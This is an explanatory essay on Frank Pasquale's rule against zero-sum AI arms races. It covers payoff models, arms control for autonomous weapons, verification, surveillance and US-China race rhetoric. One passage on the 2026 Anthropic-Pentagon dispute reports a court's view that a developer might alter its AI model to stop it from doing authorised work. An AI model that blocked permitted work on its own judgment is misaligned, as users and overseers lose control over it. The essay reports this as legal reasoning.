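# Frank Pasquale on AI arms races and autonomous weapons

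## What Pasquale means by a zero-sum arms race

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School, proposed four rules for the people who build and own AI in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). The third concerns arms races, which are contests in which each side spends to get ahead but the other side's spending cancels the gain. He is thinking first of armies, but he also applies the rule to banks, stock exchanges and advertising.

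### Four laws for builders and owners

Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the book, gives the laws in this order:

1. Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them.
2. They should not counterfeit humanity.
3. They should not intensify zero-sum arms races.
4. They must always indicate their creators, controllers and owners.

The title alludes to Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 short story "Runaround" gave fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov wrote his laws for the robots to follow, while Pasquale addresses his to the people who build robots, because actual lawmaking works that way. In a January 2021 interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger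 on the Brooklyn Law School website, Pasquale said that he shares Asimov's aim of having robots serve human welfare, but also wants a large and widely spread group of people to control robotics.

The third law has to address people, whereas Asimov's laws address robots. A share-trading program that injures nobody and obeys its owner satisfies Asimov's laws, but it can still take part in a race that leaves every trading firm poorer. The waste comes from many owners deciding to pay for speed, so a rule against it has to apply to the owners.

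### From job interviews to military robots

Pasquale worked out the idea behind the third law years before the book, in writings about lawyers, students and consumers. Those writings dealt with positional competition, in which people compete for rank and what matters is having more than others. Pasquale (2006), in *A Sketch of My Paper on PPEI* ("primarily position-enhancing information"), used the example of a designer suit for a job interview. If one applicant buys the suit, he looks better than the rest. If every applicant buys one, nobody gains an advantage and everyone has paid for a suit. Rank is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss, so an applicant can rise only if others fall.

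His main example in the draft was an imaginary test-preparation course that guarantees 20 extra points for $100,000. While only a few students can afford it, the course turns money into an educational advantage. As the price drops, more students feel pressure to enrol, and those who don't fall further behind. Once everyone takes the course, all scores rise by the same amount and no one gains an advantage. Pasquale objects that the course is unfair while few students can take it, and separately that it is wasteful once it is common.

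Pasquale then applied the argument to technology in a December 2006 blog post, *Arms Races, Values, and Technology Regulation*. He pointed to the "highway arms race" in sport utility vehicles, whose extra weight shifts deaths in crashes from their own occupants to people in ordinary cars. He developed the post into a 2007 law review article, "Technology, Competition, and Values", which argued that lawmakers should watch technologies that help people turn economic advantage into social advantage without adding much to overall welfare. He also warned of technologies that erode the values people use to judge technology. Some drugs might do both, by improving a competitor's performance and dulling any qualms about the competition. His proposed remedies included an "inequality impact statement", modelled on environmental impact statements.

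Debates about cognition-enhancing drugs usually set the liberty of users against equality. In a later essay, *Cognition-Enhancing Drugs*, Pasquale (2010) pointed out that people who would rather refuse the drugs have a liberty at stake too. He wrote that a free choice to take a mood-enhancing drug can turn into "a de facto requirement of market competition", and gave the example of students who feel they must take attention-enhancing drugs to keep up in final examinations. He cited no survey, so the example illustrates the mechanism without showing how common it is. The example adds to those of the suit and the test course by showing how an optional technology becomes compulsory without anyone ordering it, as each new user puts those who abstain at a greater disadvantage.

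By 2019 Pasquale was applying the idea to military robots. In *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI*, Onians (2019) reported for Agence France-Presse on remarks Pasquale made at a robotics conference at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The rule on arms races was then second on his list. Pasquale said that an investment in military robotics or AI should bring an advantage "not going to be just immediately canceled out by your enemies". Otherwise it is "money down a hole", because one side builds a robot to detect an attack, the other builds a robot to detect the detector, and neither ever finishes.

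### The payoffs, worked through

A small example shows why states enter such races even when they can foresee the waste. The numbers are illustrative and not Pasquale's. Two states, A and B, can each build a robot force at a cost of 10. A state that builds alone takes 15 from the other, say in territory or trade concessions. If both build, the forces cancel out and neither state takes anything. A's result is listed first in each cell.

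| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −15 | −10, −10 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 15 − 10 = 5 by building. If B builds, A loses 15 by refraining, but by building it blocks the transfer and loses only the 10 it spent. Building leaves A better off by 5 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build and end at −10, although each would have had 0 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Pasquale used the term in his 2006 draft for a lawyer deciding whether to buy a report on which judges favor patent holders, when she suspects that her opponent has already bought one.

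Only the transfer in this contest is zero-sum, since one state gains the 15 that the other loses. The two states' combined result falls from 0 if neither builds to −10 if one does and −20 if both do. In a strictly zero-sum contest, the total would be the same whatever the states did, and they could save nothing by agreeing to stop. Pasquale's phrase makes most sense as a description of a costly race for a zero-sum prize.

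The table also shows that a state that stops alone drops from −10 to −15, while its rival rises from −10 to 5. A reviewer of the book, in *Book Reviews*, asks for arguments that would convince even the most militaristic governments that developing autonomous weapons is against their own interests. With these payoffs, such an argument works for two states acting together but not for either one acting alone. Pasquale's 2019 test has the same limitation. If A expects B to build, A's spending fails the test because B will immediately cancel the advantage, yet A is still better off building. The test identifies spending that both sides would benefit from giving up together, but it doesn't give either side a reason to go first.

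Building is the better choice only while the prize is larger than the cost. If the prize fell below 10, or the cost rose above 15, each state would do better not to build, whatever the other did. In *New Laws of Robotics*, the slides for a talk on the book, Pasquale (2020) listed ways to raise the cost of autonomous weapons, including liability for accidents and taxes on defence contractors. He has also proposed shrinking the prize for races in the marketplace.

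### Everyday arms races

In an interview with the poet and law professor Lawrence Joseph, Pasquale called the military the most obvious application of the third law, then turned to "everyday arms races", in which people feel they must buy the newest technology, or reveal more about themselves to automated decision-makers, just to beat their competitors. His examples were high-frequency trading, disclosure to lenders and bidding for advertising space.

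High-frequency trading fits the payoff table best. Firms use algorithms to trade in fractions of a second, and a firm profits when its order arrives before a rival's. In the podcast interview *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale* (Money on the Left, 2020), Pasquale described a firm that digs a tunnel under the Allegheny Mountains so that its orders travel faster between New York and Chicago. A competitor then has to match the tunnel or lose the trades. Pasquale proposes that when two orders arrive within the same millisecond, the exchange should use something other than speed to decide who gets the trade. Firms would then gain nothing from a lead of a few microseconds and would have no reason to dig the tunnel.

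He made a similar point about the courts. A landlord's software might send out eviction papers in bulk, and tenants might get a bot that answers each letter instantly, until the legal system consists of machines sending documents to one another. That would be wasteful, but it is less clearly zero-sum than the trading example, because a tenant who would otherwise have left the letter unanswered benefits from the bot, even if the landlord's next program takes away part of that benefit.

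Lending is harder to describe as a zero-sum arms race. Banks want applicants to reveal more and more in return for better terms, and every applicant who agrees may make those who don't look like worse risks. In *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, a 2021 review of the book, Chappe calls this an "arms race for ratings and rankings", in which people release more and more personal data to gain access to services. But Pasquale's slides also describe a borrower named Vina, whose credit file is too thin for an ordinary loan. A new lender offers her good terms if it may copy everything on her phone during the loan and resell the data. She gets a car loan and repays it on time. Both she and the lender gain, so their exchange isn't zero-sum. Her privacy is still a concern, though, because trade secrecy prevents her from finding out where her data went.

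In advertising, Pasquale complains that Google, Facebook and Amazon make smaller businesses bid against one another for customers' attention. When one shop bids more, the others have to bid more too, while the supply of attention stays much the same. The money goes to the platform rather than vanishing as it does in a suit or a tunnel. Pasquale calls the platforms "parasitic middlemen", so he is objecting to who ends up with the money. In the terms of his 2006 draft, the advertising race is therefore a stronger example of unfair competition than of wasteful competition.

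In all three markets a legislature or regulator could bind every competitor at once, so no firm would suffer for holding back alone. Pasquale leaves the details open. In *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, another review of the book, Squitieri objects that Pasquale says little about who should enforce his laws beyond pointing to independent agencies like those of the New Deal. The problem is worse between states, which have no regulator above them.

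### Telling waste from useful competition, and from defence

Pasquale never gives a criterion that would settle a disputed case. He came nearest in 2006, when he distinguished tools that people use only to outdo others from tools such as medicines, which help their users directly. The example of the test-preparation course suggests asking how much of a technology's benefit is left once everyone has it. The extra 20 points give no advantage once everyone has them, while a drug that cures a disease keeps nearly all of its benefit.

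Most technologies fall in between, and the payoff example can be extended to cover them. Suppose each robot force is also useful for something else, such as clearing mines, and this use is worth 12 to its owner whatever the other state does. If both states build, each now ends at 2 instead of −10, and both are better off than if neither had built. If the separate use is worth only 4, each ends at −6 and the race is still wasteful. Applying the rule therefore depends on how much the separate use is worth, and people who want to build have an incentive to estimate that value high.

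Pasquale knew of this difficulty. In the 2006 draft he conceded that positional competition is often mixed with more useful kinds, and he listed critics, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Virginia Postrel, who think that accounts like his understate the benefits. A contest over clothes, for example, may produce better clothes. Pasquale says he "sidesteps" the criticism. He relies in part on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people should not receive one social good merely because they have another. That principle is a reason to call some contests unfair, but it does not measure what society would lose by stopping them.

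The economist Robert Frank, whose models of positional competition Pasquale draws on, uses a different criterion in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*. He borrows John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and argues that many positional contests meet this condition because they do large, tangible harm to people who are ill-equipped to avoid it. But ordinary competition also harms people, as when a good bakery puts a bad one out of business, so proof of harm does not by itself identify the wasteful races.

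In the writings and interviews around the book, Pasquale relies on judgment instead. He told Money on the Left that his laws are "drenched in political economic judgments about what's productive and what's not". In practice he sorts by sector. He wants more investment in health care, education, journalism and the arts, and less in the military, policing and private finance. In Pasquale and Vaheesan's *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, a 2020 interview, he adds that money should move away from technology for "ranking, rating, sorting, and punishing people". Sector is a rough guide at best, because test preparation, his leading example of a wasteful race, belongs to education, and the attention drugs students take come from the pharmaceutical industry.

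In his slides, Pasquale grants that some autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) "seem necessary or good", and he gives defensive cyberwarfare as an example. On a later slide, he presents the foreign-policy realists' view that defensive capabilities easily become offensive ones. If they are right, exempting defensive weapons would allow much of what the third law is meant to prevent, because a defence that blocks retaliation also makes it safer to strike first.

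The 2019 test does not close this gap. Pasquale did not say how quickly an advantage must be cancelled to count as "immediately" cancelled. An advantage that no enemy could ever cancel would also pass the test, although it would give one state lasting dominance, which he plainly does not want. In the slides, he rejects military supremacy as a goal because it is "not a generalizable principle", since states cannot all be supreme at once.

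## The case for arms control on autonomous weapons

The sixth chapter of *New Laws of Robotics* is about war, where no regulator can bind all the competitors. States have to bind themselves, through arms control, which means agreed limits on making, holding or using weapons. Pasquale wants governments to stop developing killer robots, but he sees serious problems with a total ban. He therefore also proposes measures that would make these weapons more expensive and easier to trace to an owner, and make it harder to find engineers to build them.

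### From Robotic Park to a ban

In his 2020 slides, Pasquale starts from a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Domingos imagined a "Robotic Park", a massive robot factory surrounded by ten thousand square miles of jungle, part of it urban, where robots evolve by Darwinian selection into the best possible killing machines. He suggested it at a workshop held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and recalled that an officer replied, "That's feasible." One officer's remark is weak evidence about military plans, but the thought experiment shows how robots can grow steadily more lethal without making anyone safer, because each design only has to beat the other designs.

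Pasquale thinks states risk running the same process on one another. In the book excerpt, he argues that AI raises the stakes of falling behind, because the new weapons promise to be more targeted and quicker to deploy. He told Joseph that if states keep spending more on killer robots, the result can only be "the chaos of slaughter" or a "frozen order" that rests on "mechanical intimidation", in which fear of the machines keeps everyone in place.

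Pasquale's "can only" is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union intimidated each other with nuclear weapons for decades, but from 1987 they also agreed to destroy many of them. His prediction is more plausible for an arms race without negotiations, which is why he wants them.

Pasquale also objects on moral grounds. He told Money on the Left that people who inflict violence should bear some danger themselves, because their violence gets its legitimacy from that risk. This objection also applies to weapons that aren't autonomous. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone, for example, chooses every target but faces no more risk than the owner of an autonomous weapon.

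Campaigners for a ban, whom Pasquale calls abolitionists, take the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers as their models. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is much narrower. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, which few armies badly wanted, but allows those that measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons are a broad class, like biological weapons, and many armies want them.

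Pasquale himself lists three problems for the abolitionists. A ban would leave out nuclear weapons, which seem a far more severe threat. It would also cover the defensive systems he thinks are necessary. And autonomous weapons are "already here", in the words of the law professor Rebecca Crootof, so states can't ban them categorically.

The first problem is the least serious, since a treaty on one weapon can be worth having even if a worse weapon exists. Crootof's point has limits, because states have given up weapons they already held, including chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. But many warships carry guns that, once switched on, track and shoot down incoming missiles without another order. Navies have relied on these guns since about 1980 and are unlikely to give them up. Her point therefore counts against a total ban, but not against rules on particular weapons or uses.

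### A person answerable for every machine

Pasquale's fourth law, that robotic systems and AI must always indicate their creators, controllers and owners, would apply to any weapons a ban still allowed. In the excerpt he warns that facial recognition databases and cheap micro-drones could together make "an anonymous global assassination force". He would require the maker of any robot to build in limits on how its code can change and a record of what influenced it. Anyone who disables those limits becomes responsible for what the robot does next. Under this rule, the owner of Robotic Park would be responsible for machines that no engineer had designed.

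How much control the responsible person must have is less clear. If that person only has to answer for the attack afterwards, a state can field an autonomous weapon and name the commander who launched it as responsible. But Pasquale told Joseph that the responsible persons must be able to check any action the AI takes. Taken literally, this requirement would prohibit all autonomous weapons, since they attack without further human intervention.

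The stricter rule is a military handicap because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and armies want autonomy partly so that the drone can still finish its attack. The looser rule is less of a handicap but is easy to evade, because a government planning a deniable assassination will leave its name off the drone.

### Engineers with a licence to lose

Pasquale also looks for restraint among the people who write the software. He describes engineers at large American AI firms who refuse to build killer robots, and uses Google to show both the virtues and the limits of refusal. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse. In 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

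In the interview with Selinger on the Brooklyn Law School website, Pasquale suggested giving software engineers "a license to lose", as doctors have. His example was an engineer who helps to build a scam, but the idea would also apply to weapons. An engineer who refuses alone is easy to replace, and a company can fire even a thousand who refuse together. If any engineer would legally lose her licence for doing the work, she can tell her employer that nobody else will do it either.

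Licensing would bind all competing engineers at once, just as a rule against rewarding speed would bind all trading firms. But it would apply in only one country, where the government that issues the licences also buys the weapons. If that government were set on having them, it could exempt military work. Licensing would be more useful in a country that had already agreed to hold back, because engineers who knew of a secret programme would have a professional reason to report it.

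### Precision, defence and definitions

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Opponents think a ban could lead to more deaths. *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, the introduction to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate on the question, gives their view that such weapons would commit fewer atrocities than people do, and that developing them might even be a moral duty. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a similar case in 2009, arguing that robots might follow the laws of armed conflict more consistently than soldiers because they do not panic or take revenge.

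Whether a robot can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian is an empirical question, and cheap weapons could also make attacks more frequent. But if Arkin is right, his argument weakens Pasquale's charge of waste. When both sides have robot forces, neither may be able to conquer the other, but civilians still benefit if both forces aim more carefully. Like mine clearing in the earlier example, precision would remain a benefit when both sides have it.

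Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that states need them for defence, because some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond and a state can't count on its rivals to hold back. Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, traces this outlook to realism, the theory that states must rely on their own military strength. She thinks it helps explain why China, Russia and the United States have joined in opposing a ban. According to Brooklyn Law School's *Humanizing Automation* (2021), more than two dozen countries had sought a ban at the United Nations by 2021, while the United States and Russia tried to block it.

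Autonomous weapons are also hard to define. The term can cover a missile that picks its target after launch, a vehicle that patrols for weeks or, in future, a system that runs a whole operation, and a rule that suits one may make no sense for another. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, sees the greatest danger in generals who trust their dashboards too much. He worries less about killer drones, he says in the ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A ban on weapons that attack by themselves would not address the danger he describes, because the general still gives the order.

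Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who also worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that a comprehensive ban is unlikely to succeed. He says the success of past bans depended on how horrible a weapon seemed, how useful it was and how many states had to cooperate. Autonomous weapons are useful and many states can build them, so at least two of these factors count against a ban. Scharre thinks narrower agreements, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, have a better chance. Both he and Pasquale doubt a total ban, but neither concludes that states should do nothing.

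### What verification would have to achieve

Under any of these agreements, each party would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Horowitz told The Economist that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques" (Penn Today, *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*). Inspectors and satellites can count missiles and silos, but autonomy depends largely on software, and an update may allow a drone to operate without a pilot.

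The earlier payoff example shows how good the checking would have to be. Suppose A and B agree not to build, which leaves each at 0. A state that builds in secret still pays 10 and takes 15, so it gains 5. Let *p* be the chance that the other state detects the cheating and *F* the penalty that follows. Cheating is worth 5 − *pF* on average, so restraint holds only if *pF* exceeds 5. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 10. With a 10% chance, it must exceed 50, five times the cost of the robot force.

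The simplest penalty is for the other state to start building too. If the other state detects the cheating early enough to block the transfer, the cheater ends at −10 instead of 5. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, on average. The agreement therefore holds if *p* is above one in three, which is a demanding standard for software.

Pasquale's proposals for raising the cost of autonomous weapons would make cheating easier to deter. If liability for accidents raises the cost of a robot force from 10 to 14, an undetected cheat now gains 1 and a detected one ends at −14. With a chance of detection *p*, the expected value of cheating is 1 − 15*p*, so a chance just above one in fifteen is enough to make cheating a losing choice.

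But the cheating government controls many of these costs. It can shield its secret programme from lawsuits. A tax on defence contractors may raise the price it pays for weapons, but it also collects the tax. Pasquale also suggests damage to reputation and pressure from socially responsible investors, which affect companies that sell openly but hardly affect a secret state laboratory.

### An appeal to the militaries' own interests

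The reviewer in *Book Reviews*, an article on the philosophy repository PhilArchive, calls the war chapter the least developed in the book and thinks it deserved more serious legal analysis. The reviewer points out that the arms race has been going on for some time. American military agencies have sponsored AI research for decades, and autonomous sentry robots have guarded the Korean border. The reviewer thinks only immediate consequences will persuade militaristic governments to hold back, because "militaries are preparing for the next war".

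The third law forbids intensifying arms races as well as starting them, so saying that the race has already begun is not a strong objection to it. The demand for short-term arguments is harder to meet. Pasquale writes in the slides that perhaps the only way to counter realism is "with more realism", and he turns to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Schelling observed that the American defence budget restrained the Western arms buildup under President Eisenhower. The motive was mainly economic, but Schelling thought it was partly a wish not to aggravate the race. Even in 1959, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, the administration was reluctant to begin crash programmes.

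Saving money is the kind of immediate self-interest the reviewer asks for, but it can also lead a government to build more weapons. The American nuclear stockpile grew more than tenfold during Eisenhower's presidency, partly because he saw nuclear weapons as a cheaper defence than large armies. A thrifty government might choose cheap autonomous drones for the same reason. Schelling's example supports Pasquale's argument only if autonomous weapons come to cost more than the alternatives.

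Pasquale's larger aim is "genuine multipolarity", in which the biggest military spenders cut back and the laggards spend more on their own defence. He asks his audience to imagine NATO without the United States leading it. The laggards might gain, but the dominant states would have to give up their lead. Some countries would also arm more heavily, although the policy is intended to slow arms races.

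Pasquale adds that predicting an arms race can help cause one. In the payoff example, though, each state does better by building weapons regardless of what it expects the other to do, so calmer predictions would not change either state's choice. They would matter only once detection and penalties had made it better for each state to hold back when the other does.

The risk of hacking is a more immediate argument for arms control. Pasquale says the arms races that realists expect include one to hijack the other side's weapons. Generals who expect this race have reason to hesitate before fielding robots that an enemy could turn against them, though they might ask for better security instead.

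### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried on its own to limit how the Pentagon used its Claude models. It allowed their use for national security but prohibited two uses, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) lists as fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February it refused, according to the account of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

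President Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Small Wars Journal, it had applied that label only to foreign adversaries before. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days, and Anthropic sued three days later.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government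 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

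The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models before the courts had finished. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by 11 September it expected to move all its classified AI work off those models by October and had begun deploying advanced models tuned for military use. This is close to what Pasquale predicted for the engineer who refuses alone, since Anthropic lost a customer but the Pentagon went on acquiring military AI. A law or treaty against fully autonomous weapons would have changed the dispute, because building them would no longer have counted as a "lawful use".

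Katsas's reasoning also exposes a gap in Pasquale's fourth law, which calls for responsible people who can check any action an AI takes. Pasquale names creators, controllers and owners together, as if they would agree. In this case the creator and the user disagreed about what the system should do, and the majority accepted that a creator's power to intervene could itself threaten national security. A rule for weapons would have to specify whose decision prevails.

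### A new command and a UN drafting process

The Pentagon plans to unite its drone efforts under one command, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for starting operations. Many military drones have human pilots, so the plan is not a decision to let machines choose their own targets. But it makes Pasquale's proposal to move state budgets away from military robotics harder to carry out, because a permanent command will have staff and officers with a stake in its funding.

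In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged governments to act. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that governments had left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

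The decision gives Pasquale's side a negotiation, which it lacked in 2020, but does not yet limit any weapon. A nonbinding text would probably carry small penalties, and in the payoff example small penalties work only if detection is very likely. The text could still be useful if it settled which weapons count as autonomous, since nobody can detect a violation until states agree on what one is. The experts have two years, until November 2028, to produce a draft. That deadline is about thirteen months after the Pentagon wants its new command to be operating.

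## Surveillance and the call to win an AI race with China

Pasquale applies the third law to surveillance as well as weapons. A government can limit its own police without waiting for a treaty, which ought to make surveillance easier to control than autonomous weapons. But people who want the United States to win an AI race with China often treat privacy law and other rules on AI companies as a handicap the country can't accept.

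### Army tools in police hands

In the book excerpt, Pasquale warns that "invasive technologies pioneered by armies" could spread beyond the battlefield. His first example is police forces that want to use facial recognition to scan crowds for criminals. According to the review *Humanizing Automation* on the Brooklyn Law School website, he also objects to governments and police departments racing to track people through their phones. He told Money on the Left about a classroom system from the Chinese company Hikvision that photographs every student's face each second and analyses it for attentiveness. He hopes teachers' unions will resist such products.

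Pasquale warns mainly about China's social credit system. He writes that the government uses scores built from surveillance data to decide which trains and planes people may board, which hotels they may stay in and which schools their children may attend. This makes the system sound more unified than it is, because China has no single national score. Most travel bans come from blacklists, chiefly a court list of people who have not obeyed a judgment, while some cities have run their own scoring schemes. A blacklist can be unjust, but it is not the "ranking and rating everyone at all times" that Pasquale calls oppressive.

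Pasquale accepts some surveillance, such as public health tracking that speeds up contact tracing during an epidemic. Contact tracers may use the same phone location data that he doesn't want police to collect, so he is judging the technology by its use. A contact tracer can also tell people that she is calling because they were near someone infected.

Pasquale wants police to meet a similar standard. Drawing on law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, he writes in the book that authorities must give a plausible account of why they investigate someone, not just a statistical one. He traces the principle largely to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures.

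A computer match is a poor reason by itself. Suppose 100 wanted people live in a city of one million, and a facial recognition system flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 wanted people and about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. Brennan-Marquez's standard also requires an explanation of what the person is supposed to have done, which even a reliable score doesn't provide.

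The standard protects people the police single out. It gives less protection to a crowd the police scan before they suspect anyone, or to a traveller whom a railway turns away without investigation.

### Oppression without a race

Police forces, unlike rival armies, don't usually cancel out one another's spending. If one city buys facial recognition, the next city's cameras work as well as before. The two states in the payoff example would both have been better off if neither had built a robot force. But if all police forces gave up facial recognition, each would lose a tool it values, and the people they no longer watched would benefit.

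Some surveillance fits Pasquale's definition of an arms race. Intelligence agencies spend money to spy on one another and keep one another out. If cameras drive burglars into the next town, that town has to buy cameras too. People may also compete for better scores, much as borrowers do when they disclose more to lenders.

But a government that scored all its citizens would oppress them even if no other government did the same and nobody competed for a higher score. Pasquale's own reason for limiting surveillance is that the state may be tempted to seek "complete control over citizens". He is objecting to domination, and his objection would hold even if the spending were not wasteful.

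The distinction matters because a state that gives up a weapon alone may lose to a rival that keeps it, whereas a state that forbids its police to score everyone gives its rival no obvious advantage. People who argue that it does usually point to data. *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2019) describes the conventional story, in which the United States holds back from collecting personal data while China does not, so China can feed more data into its systems and build more powerful AI.

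Images of faces and records of movements help companies build better surveillance systems, but they are less useful for the language models now at the centre of the competition, which learn largely from text and code. A Chinese lead in facial recognition would therefore be weak evidence that American privacy law is holding back American AI in general.

### Pasquale's few remarks on great-power rivalry

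Pasquale has said little about China as a reason not to regulate AI. He comes closest in his 2020 slides, where he describes realists who expect "endless arms races" in surveillance, robotics and hacking. He replies that an arms race helps no one and asks whether it would lead to domination by the strongest. He then asks how realistic or desirable a "Pax Americana/Sinica" would be, meaning a peace resting on American or Chinese supremacy. He doubts both versions, but in the slides he only poses the question.

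His other remarks are about American companies. In the 2020 interview, Pasquale and Vaheesan discussed the first Trump administration's AI policy, which Pasquale summed up as "shovel more money and power to the biggest American tech firms". He did not connect the policy with China.

Pasquale addressed the speed of AI development more directly in an article on copyright, *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024), which proposed a levy on AI companies to pay the authors whose works they use for training. Some critics had said that paying authors would stop progress in AI. Pasquale and Sun replied that even a $50 million levy would be less than a thousandth of Microsoft's 2023 profit. They also argued that slowing AI "is not an obvious harm", citing the 2023 open letter in which leaders in the field called for a pause.

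In this reply, they weigh the value of AI against harms such as deepfakes and environmental damage. They don't say what happens if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, which someone who believes in the race would ask.

### Race rhetoric against regulation

Other critics directly challenge race rhetoric, the claim that a country must beat a rival in AI, which people use to argue for spending or against regulation. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes industry and national security figures using the claim about China to resist regulation of large American technology companies. The institute, a research group where Pasquale was a fellow in 2020, found the argument in debates over antitrust, data privacy and government support for AI.

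The rhetoric has since become more prominent. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That week Trump scrapped President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Thibaut (2025) attributes this in large part to the argument that regulation would stop American companies from out-innovating China.

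Later that year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. A technology industry lobbyist defended the moratorium by saying the country was "in a race with China" and that a state-by-state system would slow it down.

People who make this argument often profit from it, since a company that escapes regulation saves money whether or not China is catching up. Their motive is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

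### The case for winning

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength. The plan proposed removing regulations that hinder AI, building data centres and power supply faster, and exporting American AI to allies.

The argument for winning the race gets its moral force from the fear of authoritarian dominance. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China). Pasquale shares part of this fear. A government that uses AI to control its own citizens could export the same tools, or use military superiority to intimidate countries that object. If American restraint is likely to lead to this, it could produce more of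 the surveillance that the third law is meant to limit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive within a few years, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead militarily by concentrating its talent and money on weapons. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might lead alone. Amodei was unsure how long that lead would last, but he thought AI that helps to build better AI might make it durable.

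### How long a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that the race has no finish line. The space race had one, which was putting people on the Moon, but in military AI each side keeps adding capabilities and the other side copies them. The only lasting victory, they argue, would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think leaders who want this should say so openly.

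They also argue that the leader's progress helps its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

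Because the race has no finish line, any lead is temporary, but it can still be valuable. An army that is a year ahead when a war starts benefits even if its enemy would have caught up later. Arbel and Tokson accept that American superiority has some value. They also grant that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy.

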